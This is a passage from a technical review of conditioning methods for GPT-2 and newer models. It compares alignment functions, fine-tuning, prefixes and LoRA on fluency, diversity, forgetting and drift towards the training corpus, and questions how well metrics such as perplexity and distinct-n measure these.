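Garbled text has a high perplexity, but so does original text, while dull text has a low one. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested GPT-2 large on 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and it rose for only 2.4 per cent of the passages. In a similar test, removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.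 Perplexity also varied with length. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. Scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens, and Yu and colleagues' texts had at most 40.

Their samples show that repetitive text can have lower perplexity than less repetitive text. A text from ACB, their best version, begins "The president of the country isn't in office. The president isn't in office." and has a perplexity of 13. Another begins "The potato seems to be a slow, vomiting, and hungry thing" and has a perplexity of 66, although it is grammatical and less repetitive.

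Perplexity also depends on the sampling procedure. GPT-2 medium scored 37.8 with nucleus sampling, but 10.9 when Yu and colleagues drew each token from only the ten most likely. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts sampled the same way.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The soup was good and the bread was good" has nine words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. Seven of its eight two-word sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 0.88. Adding "The wine was good too" adds five words but only two new ones, so distinct-1 falls to 8/14, or 0.57.

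Longer texts therefore score lower even if their vocabulary is just as varied. Psychologists studying children's speech with the same ratio had met this problem decades earlier. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) corrects for length by dividing the number of different words by the number expected from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V words, which is V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]. Across ten methods of training dialogue systems, the correction raised the score's rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. However, it does little for small samples. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the expected number for 1,200 words is 1,176, so the score changes by only 2 per cent.

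A high distinct-1 doesn't prove quality, since a random list of words would score close to 1. Researchers can calculate the ratio for each text, which detects repetition within it, or for several texts together, which also detects texts that resemble one another. Yu and colleagues write that they averaged over all generated sentences, but they probably pooled the texts for each prompt first, because the base model's score of 0.49 would be very low for a single text of 40 tokens.

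No single score captures every kind of similarity between texts, so *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting three that overlap little: how much a compression program can shrink the texts, how often long word sequences recur, and Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases each text shares with the others.

### Classifiers, people and AI judges

Yu and colleagues measured control over sentiment with a classifier they trained on IMDb film reviews. It correctly classified 88.5 per cent of other IMDb reviews, but it may be less accurate on texts about other subjects, such as lakes and potatoes. A fine-tuned model that writes like a film reviewer produces text that resembles the classifier's training data. The topic classifiers have a similar weakness, because Yu and colleagues trained them on articles from the same two corpora as the language models.

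When Yu and colleagues trained ACB only on very positive and very negative reviews, the average probability of the intended sentiment was 59 per cent, but this combined 81 per cent for positive texts with only 37 per cent for negative ones. The model therefore often wrote something positive when the label was "negative".

Human raters can judge whether a text makes sense, but their time is expensive, and their ratings depend on which texts they see. Yu and colleagues asked people to rate language quality from 1 to 5 but showed them only the samples that best matched the attribute, so the ratings don't measure the quality of typical output.

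Many researchers now use a large language model to judge fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots or socks. An OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, expressing the concept and following the prompt. To check these ratings, the researchers rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency score matched the judge's for 1,004 texts and differed by two points for 15. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the prompt, where the judge was more lenient than the researchers.

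Across 48 combinations of model and method, the judge's fluency scores had a correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with distinct-1 within each text. This is mainly because steering vectors and similar methods often failed by repeating phrases such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which are easy to predict and so have low perplexity. Fine-tuned models wrote fluent but ornate sentences, which raised perplexity. Macocco and colleagues warn that distinct-1 may miss damage subtler than repetition.

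### The sentiment experiment of 2021

Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-2 medium with 15 openings, such as "The lake" and "The potato", and generated 30 texts for each combination of opening and sentiment, for a total of 900 texts per method. The control column gives the average probability, in per cent, that a text has the intended sentiment.

| Method | GPT-2's weights | Control | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-3 |
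|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unchanged | 49.2 | 37.8 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| A (basic alignment function) | Frozen | 52.6 | 40.2 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| AC (with a corpus representation) | Frozen | 68.9 | 48.8 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| ACK (AC with a penalty) | Frozen | 64.9 | 52.7 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| ACB (with subtraction) | Frozen | 64.5 | 36.6 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| PPLM | Frozen | 57.0 | 54.0 | 0.44 | 0.79 for distinct-2, 0.88 for distinct-3 |
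| GeDi | Frozen | 40.0 | 63.5 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Full fine-tuning | All updated | 78.8 | 55.6 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The clearest difference is in diversity. A quarter of the three-word sequences in the fine-tuned model's texts were repeats, compared with about a tenth for every alignment function. Length can hardly explain this, because the base model often writes up to the 40-token limit, so the fine-tuned model's texts can't have been much longer. Stronger control may explain some of it, because texts that all praise something tend to share words. But AC raised control by almost 20 points over the base model with hardly any loss of diversity.

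The results for fluency are mixed. Full fine-tuning raised perplexity 47 per cent above the base model's, but it was also 29 per cent higher with AC and 39 per cent higher with ACK. Only A and ACB stayed close to the base model, and A barely controlled the sentiment. AC's model was frozen too, so ACB's lower perplexity must come from how Yu and colleagues trained the vectors and sampled the text, rather than from freezing. They write that both the penalty and the subtraction lowered perplexity, but in their figures the penalty raised it.

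The choice of training sentences had almost as large an effect. When Yu and colleagues trained AC only on strongly positive and negative reviews, its perplexity fell from 48.8 to 38.5, while control stayed nearly the same at 67.0 per cent. Distinct-1 fell slightly, to 0.45.

ACB's perplexity was slightly lower than the base model's, but this doesn't mean that ACB wrote better. When each token was sampled from the ten most likely, the base model had the lower perplexity, at 10.9 against 13.4 for ACB. AC scored 16.5 and PPLM 17.5.

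GeDi also leaves the large model's weights unchanged, yet it had the highest perplexity and about the same distinct-1 as full fine-tuning. A frozen model can therefore lose as much variety in its vocabulary as a fine-tuned one. GeDi also controlled sentiment less well than the base model, which Yu and colleagues attribute to prompts that were more varied than GeDi's training data.

### The topic experiments

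For topics, Yu and colleagues used 20 other openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". They trained separate models on news articles from AG News and Wikipedia definitions from DBpedia.

| Corpus | Method | Control | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Base model | 25.4 | 38.0 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| AG News | AC | 63.4 | 32.4 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| AG News | ACB | 64.8 | 31.2 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
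| AG News | GeDi | 91.6 | 41.4 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| AG News | Full fine-tuning | 77.1 | 30.4 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | Base model | 6.6 | 37.4 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| DBpedia | AC | 33.0 | 60.2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| DBpedia | ACB | 32.2 | 49.9 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| DBpedia | Full fine-tuning | 59.2 | 69.1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

On AG News, the fine-tuned model was as fluent and diverse as ACB by these measures, and it controlled the topic better. The 0.8 difference in perplexity is probably noise, since the base model's two scores differ by 0.6 on the same openings. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for topics led to low language quality and much less diversity, which doesn't fit their figures for AG News.

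On DBpedia, perplexity rose by a third with ACB and by 85 per cent with full fine-tuning. ACB also kept slightly more diversity, but it reached the intended topic far less often, so part of its advantage may come from changing the text less. Yu and colleagues suspect that topics such as "educational institution" are hard to combine with openings such as "Emphasised are".

Perplexity fell on AG News and rose on DBpedia for both the frozen and the fine-tuned model. Much of the change may therefore reflect the corpus. A model that imitates news well will write text about as predictable as news, while one that imitates encyclopedia definitions may produce more names and rare words, which are harder to predict. To separate style from loss of fluency, one could use GPT-2 large to compare the perplexity of real sentences from each corpus with that of the generated ones.

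Yu and colleagues' human raters compared ACB only with GeDi, so their ratings don't show whether the fine-tuned model wrote worse. For language quality, ACB received 3.25 out of 5 on sentiment and GeDi received 2.91. On AG News, the scores were 3.62 and 3.68, almost identical even though the two methods differed by ten points in perplexity. The seven-point perplexity gap between AC and the fine-tuned model on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that readers would notice a difference.

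### Was the fine-tuned model a fair opponent?

Yu and colleagues tuned ACB's subtraction and ACK's penalty using the same measures they later reported. They don't describe any such tuning for the fine-tuned model. They trained it for ten passes through the data, compared with seven for AC and ACB. They don't give its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

The learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update) can greatly affect how much of its older abilities a model keeps after fine-tuning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks with 21 combinations of these settings, then measured nine older abilities, including programming, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. On a task about choosing software tools, one combination scored only 1.0 points lower than another with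 a higher learning rate and larger batches, but it kept 9.3 points more of the older abilities.

The settings that gave the best compromise raised accuracy on chemistry questions by 34.6 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 1.4 points. Choosing the settings by chemistry accuracy alone raised it by another 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by another 7.1. Severe forgetting began early in these runs, so the three extra training passes Yu and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model probably matter less than its learning rate.

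Gentler training isn't always enough. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9. When the drop was limited to 2 points, the gain was only 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. It instead makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current training loss. A batch with a loss of 4 then gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, which protects the model early on, when its errors are largest.

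Yu and colleagues report a single fine-tuned model whose sentiment control is much stronger than ACB's 64 per cent, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of updating all the weights from the effect of stronger control. A fair comparison would fine-tune GPT-2 with several learning rates, save checkpoints during training, and pick one whose control matches ACB's. If that checkpoint kept a distinct-1 of 0.48, fine-tuning would have no disadvantage in diversity.

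This weakness is common. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced or tested ways of fine-tuning with few trainable weights. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main rival. Only nine trained both methods more than once and reported the resulting uncertainty.

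### What fine-tuning costs recent models

Specialised models that people use can lose much of their general ability. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Sixteen were popular public models for maths or programming, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average, and one programming model lost 73.4 points on conversational question answering.

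The nutrition models show such a loss. They were trained only on English descriptions of meals. When given descriptions in other languages, they replied in the right language 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent before that training. One answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. These replies might still be grammatical, so a test of fluency alone could miss the damage. Yu and colleagues had feared that full fine-tuning could cause this kind of damage.

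Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that some of this loss was avoidable if the developers chose their settings only for performance on the special task. But the public models learned from large collections of worked solutions, and a lower learning rate might not have prevented as much of their loss. Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to write a response, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. Testing a fine-tuned model only with multiple-choice questions can therefore underestimate the harm to its writing.

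Lower learning rates also reduce the loss in other cases. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), fine-tuning on instructions always lowered scores on six tests of general ability, but less so at lower learning rates. It is therefore worth measuring general ability while choosing the settings, and a few scores can be enough. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings with three of their nine ability scores as with all nine.

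### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA may do less harm than full fine-tuning because it trains so few weights, and some tests support this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several classification tasks in a row. Forgetting of earlier tasks was 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA, although final accuracy was also lower with LoRA (59.5 per cent against 64.5). BERT doesn't write text, so this result provides little evidence about fluency.

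The results conflict for models that do write text. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about equal forgetting. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), models trained with LoRA forgot more and learned less than fully fine-tuned ones, and the gap was largest in following instructions. Li, Lu and Liu tuned the learning rate separately for six methods that train few weights and found that LoRA usually caused the least forgetting, but they didn't include full fine-tuning.

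Liu, Wang and Zhang offer an explanation for at least part of the conflict in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026). They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on web text, then fine-tuned it on maths, instructions or code. They measured forgetting by how well the model still predicted web text, which is closer to linguistic quality than a test of knowledge is. They compared whole ranges of learning rates and checkpoints. For every LoRA checkpoint, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same held for Llama-2-7B on maths.

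When Liu, Wang and Zhang instead compared only the learning rates that were best for the new task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less with a lower learning rate. Their result also required using the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) as the model's original training. With a different optimizer, full fine-tuning forgot more for the same amount of learning.

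LoRA can also preserve fluency better than some methods that train no weights. Macocco and colleagues trained very small LoRAs on 400 sentences per concept for 30 steps. The resulting texts expressed the concept more strongly and were more fluent than those from three methods that alter a frozen model's activations. In models without chat training, the three methods usually reduced fluency when they successfully expressed the concept. Macocco and colleagues didn't test alignment functions or prefixes.

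### Ways to reduce the loss

One remedy is to mix general text into the training data. The Brazilian health study replaced half of its data with general web text, but this reduced the drop on unrelated tests by only about half a point compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. Another is to penalise changes to weights that matter for the old abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty reduced forgetting by about 4 points compared with ordinary LoRA, but a stronger penalty also slowed learning.

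In self-distillation, the model trains on answers it writes itself instead of imitating supplied answers word by word. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the supplied answer in its prompt, provides target probabilities for each token. On the bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On the other two tasks, Joshi and colleagues found little difference between the methods once they had tuned both for the older abilities as well as the new task.

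Tang and colleagues' remedy uses the original, unchanged model alongside the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question, this answer and an instruction to rely on it unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. General ability scores came within 2.2 points of the original model's on average, while maths and programming scores stayed within about 2 points of the fine-tuned model's. For meals described in other languages, the share of replies in the right language rose from 1.9 to 73.7 per cent. The drawback is that two models have to answer every question. Like an alignment function, this method gives an unchanged model extra context, but the context is ordinary text, which the model can already process.

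### Better texts that are more alike

Fine-tuning on general instructions can improve a model's writing while making it less diverse. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on a broad collection of instructions and answers, using a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. An AI judge scored the output from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency.

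On short writing tasks, quality rose in all six models, but so did Self-BLEU, meaning that answers to the same prompt shared more words and phrases. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, quality rose from 3.8 to 4.2 and Self-BLEU from 12.7 to 44.5. Story continuations became less diverse in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through chat training and often produced step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story.

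This drop in diversity can't come from updating all the weights, because LoRA doesn't do that. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute it to the usual loss function, which rewards the model for putting all its probability on the one continuation in the training data. They combine two changes to it. The first raises each token's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results before calculating the loss. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The loss for the first token is then close to zero while the model still gives it only 0.8, which leaves more probability for other tokens.

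The second change, focal loss, gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. In its basic form, it multiplies a token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1. Rare patterns in the training data therefore have more influence.

With both changes, the Mistral model's Self-BLEU on the short writing tasks was 21.2 instead of 44.5, and its quality score was 4.0 instead of 4.2. A competing loss function lowered Self-BLEU to 2.9, far below the base model's, but quality fell to 2.0. Diversity scores can improve because the text has become worse, so they need to be read alongside a quality score.

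Alignment functions and prefixes are normally trained with the same loss function as ordinary fine-tuning, so training also pushes them to concentrate probability on what the corpus contains. Having few trainable weights may limit this effect. The modified loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it could train an alignment function too, but Klypa and Cherednichenko tested it only with LoRA.

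## What happens when the prompt comes from outside the training domain?

People may want positive or negative text about any subject, not only films. The 15 openings in Yu and colleagues' sentiment experiment include "The chicken", "The lake" and "The year is 1910.", and only "The movie" obviously suits a film review. The worry is that full fine-tuning on film reviews will make a model turn the other openings into film reviews too.

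A small shift in every prediction could be enough to turn the text towards film. Suppose GPT-2 is writing about a chicken and gives film-related words a total probability of 0.1 per cent at each step. The chance that at least one appears within 40 tokens is 4 per cent. Film reviews are full of such words, so training on reviews raises the words' scores, which the final softmax turns into probabilities. If these scores rise by 3 in every context, the probability at each step rises to about 2 per cent, because e³ is about 20. The chance of a film word within 40 tokens is then 55 per cent, and the text after it will probably be about a film.

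Even with its weights frozen, the language model can drift towards film words when the prompt is about something else. For a one-token attribute, the alignment function adds the same values for every text, and those values can make film words more likely in all contexts.

### Measuring corpus resemblance

Yu and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to identify whether a text came from the film reviews, AG News or DBpedia, using 2,000 examples of each. It was correct on 99.3 per cent of other examples. A method's corpus resemblance is the average probability the classifier assigns to its output having come from the corpus the method was trained on. The last column of the table compares each method's increase in corpus resemblance over the base model with the increase from full fine-tuning.

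| Method | Corpus resemblance (%) | Share of fine-tuning's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.3 | – |
| Attribute word before the prompt | 18.9 | 1% |
| Basic alignment function | 59.1 | 55% |
| AC (with a corpus representation) | 62.1 | 59% |
| ACK (AC with a penalty) | 62.8 | 60% |
| ACB (with the Bayes correction) | 24.1 | 8% |
| PPLM | 26.1 | 11% |
| GeDi | 26.3 | 11% |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2 | 100% |

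With the basic alignment function, freezing the weights prevented a little under half of the drift towards film reviews, lowering the score by 33 points compared with full fine-tuning. The corpus representation and the penalty didn't reduce the drift any further, but ACB removed most of the rest, lowering the score by another 35 points. How Yu and colleagues trained and used the vectors therefore mattered about as much as keeping the model frozen. Training only on clearer examples, the very positive and very negative reviews, did not help, with scores of 63.2 for AC and 28.1 for ACB.

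The classifier has to divide its probability among three corpora, so a text about a potato gets some probability of being a film review even if it resembles none of them. Emotional text also looks more like a review than like a news report or an encyclopedia entry, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the high scores. This resemblance can't explain the gap between ACK and ACB, because the two controlled sentiment almost equally well.

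The topic experiments allow less comparison because Yu and colleagues give no classifier scores for the base model or the alignment functions. The fully fine-tuned model scored 98.4 per cent for AG News and 58.9 per cent for DBpedia, but the base model may already have scored high. On the sentiment prompts, the classifier gave the base model's text an 18 per cent probability of being a film review, leaving 82 per cent for news and encyclopedia definitions. Some resemblance is also unavoidable when the attribute is "world" and the corpus is world news. Yu and colleagues' example of unwanted style is a chatbot that should mention nature in a conversation but instead produces a passage that reads like Wikipedia.

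Human raters also judged how much the output read like the corpus, on a scale from 1 to 5. On sentiment, ACB received 1.91 and GeDi 1.44, so people found ACB's output slightly more like a film review, whereas the classifier had scored it slightly lower than GeDi's. On AG News, ACB received 2.47 and GeDi 2.61. Both of ACB's ratings are in the lower half of the scale, but there are no ratings of the base or fine-tuned model for comparison.

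The published samples give some idea of the remaining drift. For each opening, Yu and colleagues printed whichever of 30 ACB texts their sentiment classifier ranked most negative. "The pizza" led to a complaint about a pizza box and "The road" to a road trip full of mishaps. However, "The last time" led to the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*, and "The year is 1910." led to an English salesman in Paris with family troubles, which could be a plot summary. The classifier was trained on film reviews, so it may have favoured such texts.

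### Opposed prompts

In another test, the prompt expressed the opposite of the target sentiment. Given "The food is awful" and the attribute "positive", GPT-2 with ACB generated praise for the service and the takeaway. Given "The food is amazing" and "negative", it produced a muddled story about something too expensive to buy, which did not clearly criticize the food. PPLM's positive text drifted from food to a rock musical, and GeDi's included the contradictory phrase "awful now but awesome!" Yu and colleagues conclude that their method can reverse the sentiment of a strongly worded prompt while keeping the text fluent and diverse, and that its output isn't biased towards films.

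These samples only weakly support that conclusion. Yu and colleagues show one text per method in each direction and report no success rate. A classifier also picked ACB's texts from a larger set as the best matches for the target. If only one text in 20 turned positive, a set of 30 would still contain at least one such text 79 per cent of the time. Both openings are also typical of restaurant reviews, so the samples test whether a method can overcome an opposing sentiment more than whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind of text.

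### Topics missing from the training data

A prompt can also cover a new subject while the task stays the same. The model should then apply the style of its training text to that subject. Li and Liang tested this with WebNLG, a dataset of 22,000 descriptions of DBpedia facts. Nine categories, such as monuments, appear in training, and five others appear only in the test. Clive and colleagues later repeated the comparison with T5-large. The table gives BLEU scores and the percentage by which they fall on the new categories.

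| Model | What was trained | Familiar categories | New categories | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | All weights | 64.2 | 27.7 | 57% |
| GPT-2 medium | Top two layers | 53.6 | 18.9 | 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters, 3% of model size | 60.4 | 48.3 | 20% |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters, 0.1% of model size | 54.5 | 45.1 | 17% |
| GPT-2 medium | Prefix, 0.1% of model size | 62.9 | 45.6 | 28% |
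| GPT-2 large | All weights | 65.3 | 43.1 | 34% |
| GPT-2 large | Prefix | 63.4 | 47.7 | 25% |
| T5-large | All weights | 64.9 | 54.0 | 17% |
| T5-large | All weights, with extra data | 65.8 | 56.0 | 15% |
| T5-large | Prefix | 67.0 | 55.4 | 17% |

With GPT-2 medium, full fine-tuning did slightly better than prefix-tuning on categories seen in training but far worse on new ones. Adapters work differently from prefixes but did about as well on new categories, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the pretrained weights frozen rather than from prefixes specifically.

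The result of training only the top two layers fits this explanation. This method left 22 of the 24 layers frozen, yet it scored lowest on new categories and had the largest proportional drop from its score on familiar ones. Training fewer weights was evidently not enough to protect the model when those weights were part of the original network. But this method also did worst on familiar categories, so it may just have been a poor way to learn the task.

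Part of fine-tuning's loss may have been avoidable. The validation data, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, contained only the nine familiar categories. Settings that did well on those categories may have done badly elsewhere, a pattern Joshi and colleagues later found with Qwen2.5-7B.

The prefix's lead on new categories also shrank with better models, from 17.9 points with GPT-2 medium to 4.6 with GPT-2 large and 1.4 with T5-large. T5-large is about as big as GPT-2 large, so size can't explain the whole drop, and T5-large's architecture or original training must have contributed too.

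More varied training data removed the rest of the prefix's lead. When the fine-tuned T5-large was also trained on hand-written descriptions of Wikipedia tables, it scored 0.6 points higher than the prefix on new categories. The same data made almost no difference to the prefix. Clive and colleagues argue that varied data keeps a fully fine-tuned model from fitting a narrow set of topics too closely, while a frozen model keeps its general ability anyway.

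In news summarisation, a prefix scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on topics outside the training data, although full fine-tuning had led by 1.2 points when the training and test articles covered the same topics. Li and Liang trained BART on news articles and tested it on sports articles, where the prefix scored 31.5 on ROUGE-L and full fine-tuning scored 30.3. When they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news such as health and technology, the scores were 31.5 and 31.2.

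*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* reports a similar pattern for soft prompts. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, soft prompts did better than full fine-tuning on most question sets from other sources. The lead was largest on questions from school textbooks, at 12.5 points of F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Full fine-tuning did better on DROP, another set based on Wikipedia. Freezing the model seems to help more the further the test is from the training data.

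### Training in English, testing in other languages

Frozen models also did better in a recent comparison, with some striking exceptions. A, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 87,600 English questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They tested it on XQUAD, a set of similar questions in 12 languages including English. The table gives F1 scores.

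| Method | English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA, 2.4 million weights | 86.2 | 74.1 |
| Prefix, 1.2 million weights | 90.2 | 78.1 |
| Soft prompt | 54.5 | 33.6 |

Full fine-tuning improved the answers in English but made them much worse in most other languages. In Chinese, the score fell from the base model's 59.5 to 12.7. The damage depended on the script. All six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet scored below 23, while German and Spanish scored 62. This would make sense if the model often answered in English, since an English answer shares few words with a correct answer in Chinese but may share names or numbers with one in German.

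The comparison is unfair to full fine-tuning, as A and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't have the computing power to search for good settings, and they stress that they aren't claiming full fine-tuning is inherently weaker. Full fine-tuning also scored 5.5 points below the prefix in English, the training language, which suggests that its settings were poor even there.

The comparison with LoRA is more informative because A and colleagues ran it on four models. The prefix scored 4 to 10 points higher than LoRA on all four. On a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the base model averaged 72.6, LoRA 70.2 and the prefix 79.9. Giving LoRA 32 times as many trainable weights in Llama 3.1 8B raised its average only to 76.0. Some of the prefix's lead may come from the training settings, though, since the reported learning rate of 0.003 is high for LoRA.

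The soft prompt cut Llama's average score almost in half, even though it left every weight unchanged. The English score also fell by 25 points, so the change of language was not the only problem. On Belebele, another reading test, soft prompts beat LoRA in most of the languages tested. The results therefore depended heavily on the task and on where the trained vectors entered the model.

Results on maths problems were more mixed. These problems are closer to text generation, because the model writes out its reasoning before answering. After training on 7,470 English problems, Llama's average accuracy over 11 languages fell from 25.3 to 19.3 per cent with LoRA and rose by about 4 points with a prefix. But prefixes also reduced accuracy in languages that are rare in training data, such as Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. With LLaMA-Adapter, a kind of prefix whose influence starts at zero and grows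 during training, accuracy in Telugu fell from 12.4 to 2.0 per cent, almost as low as the 0.8 per cent with LoRA.

### Does training fewer weights help?

Wang, Chen and colleagues also found an advantage for a frozen model, this time after very little training. They tested the models they had trained on one example per category using Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries that none of the methods had trained on. Their method, with a trained matrix in place of the prefix, gave the best or nearly the best combinations of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

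Full fine-tuning can do better than LoRA on unfamiliar data, even though LoRA, like conditioning a frozen model, leaves the original weights in place. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found this in a classification task, recognising harmful prompts. It tested both methods in an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and in a decoder, which reads from left to right as GPT-2 does. On WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests, full fine-tuning scored 5.8 points higher than LoRA in the encoder and 2.0 points higher in the decoder. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, the differences were 3.2 and 1.7 points, again in favour of full fine-tuning.

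Full fine-tuning also led by 2 to 3 points on prompts like the training data, so much of its advantage may come from having learned the task better. In a third test, both methods wrongly flagged many harmless prompts. LoRA's rate was 8 to 11 points higher, but repeated runs of the same method varied by about as much, so the difference could be due to chance.

The ranking was different when models had to write text. Yang and colleagues tested a small Gemma 2 model on prompts in languages other than English. LoRA kept 92 per cent of its English improvement and full fine-tuning kept 68 per cent, although they tested full fine-tuning on far fewer concepts.

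### Traces of the training subject in recent models

Recent models can also carry their training subject over to unrelated text, much as GPT-2 did with film reviews. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations across the texts.

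They then added an enlarged copy of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it responded to everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking cakes produced what looked like the start of a baking manual.

Minder and colleagues explain this in much the same way as the film-word example. The training texts all share a subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the direction of this push with the original model's values. All three models they tested then predicted their training texts less well. The Llama and Qwen models predicted unrelated web text better, so the push had been harming them outside the training domain. The Gemma model did not improve on the web text.

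The drift was often hard to see in normal use. An AI agent that could only chat with the models worked out the general purpose of the training in 39 per cent of cases, using up to 50 exchanges. When it was also given the activation differences, it succeeded in 91 per cent of cases with five exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

As with T5-large, more varied training data weakened the traces. Adding one general web text for every ten training texts weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In the smallest Llama model, one web text in ten removed the traces almost entirely, but the model also learned the invented facts less well.

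## Can learned representations be combined, or extended to attributes never trained on?

An alignment function accepts words it was not trained on, so an operator can request an attribute that no one labelled in the training data. Yu and colleagues combine two attributes by placing the vectors for both in front of the text.

### "Military" and "world + science"

The published evidence consists of one generated text for an attribute that wasn't a training label and one for a combination of attributes. Given the untrained label "military" and the prompt "The issue focused on", GPT-2 wrote about whether soldiers should be able to opt out of serving overseas. For "world" plus "science", it wrote about a claim that a White House science adviser had misstated data on global warming. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to pick the best match for each attribute, but neither of their topic classifiers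 had a "military" category, and they don't explain how they chose that text. They mention that their method beat GeDi on control and language quality in a limited human evaluation, but they don't give the scores. They also warn that success with a new word depends largely on the word and the prompt.

"Military" is a fairly easy test. News filed under "world" is often about war, so the alignment function had probably trained on military stories under another label. It is also a common word that GPT-2 had learned well, and an alignment function can only transform what the model has already learned about a word. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, show how much this can matter. They asked several open models to apply one of two logical operations to short strings of 0s and 1s, after three worked examples. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt clearly improved accuracy,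 but adding "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation and a word about 15 times rarer in print, did not help.

Combining attributes weakens each attribute and the prompt, because the attention formula divides a fixed total among them. In "The soup was", one attribute key with a score of 2 receives 40 per cent of the attention. If a second attribute has the same score, each receives 29 per cent, and the share left for the three words falls from 60 to 43 per cent. Training on one attribute at a time does not prevent combinations that disturb GPT-2.

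### Training opposed attributes together

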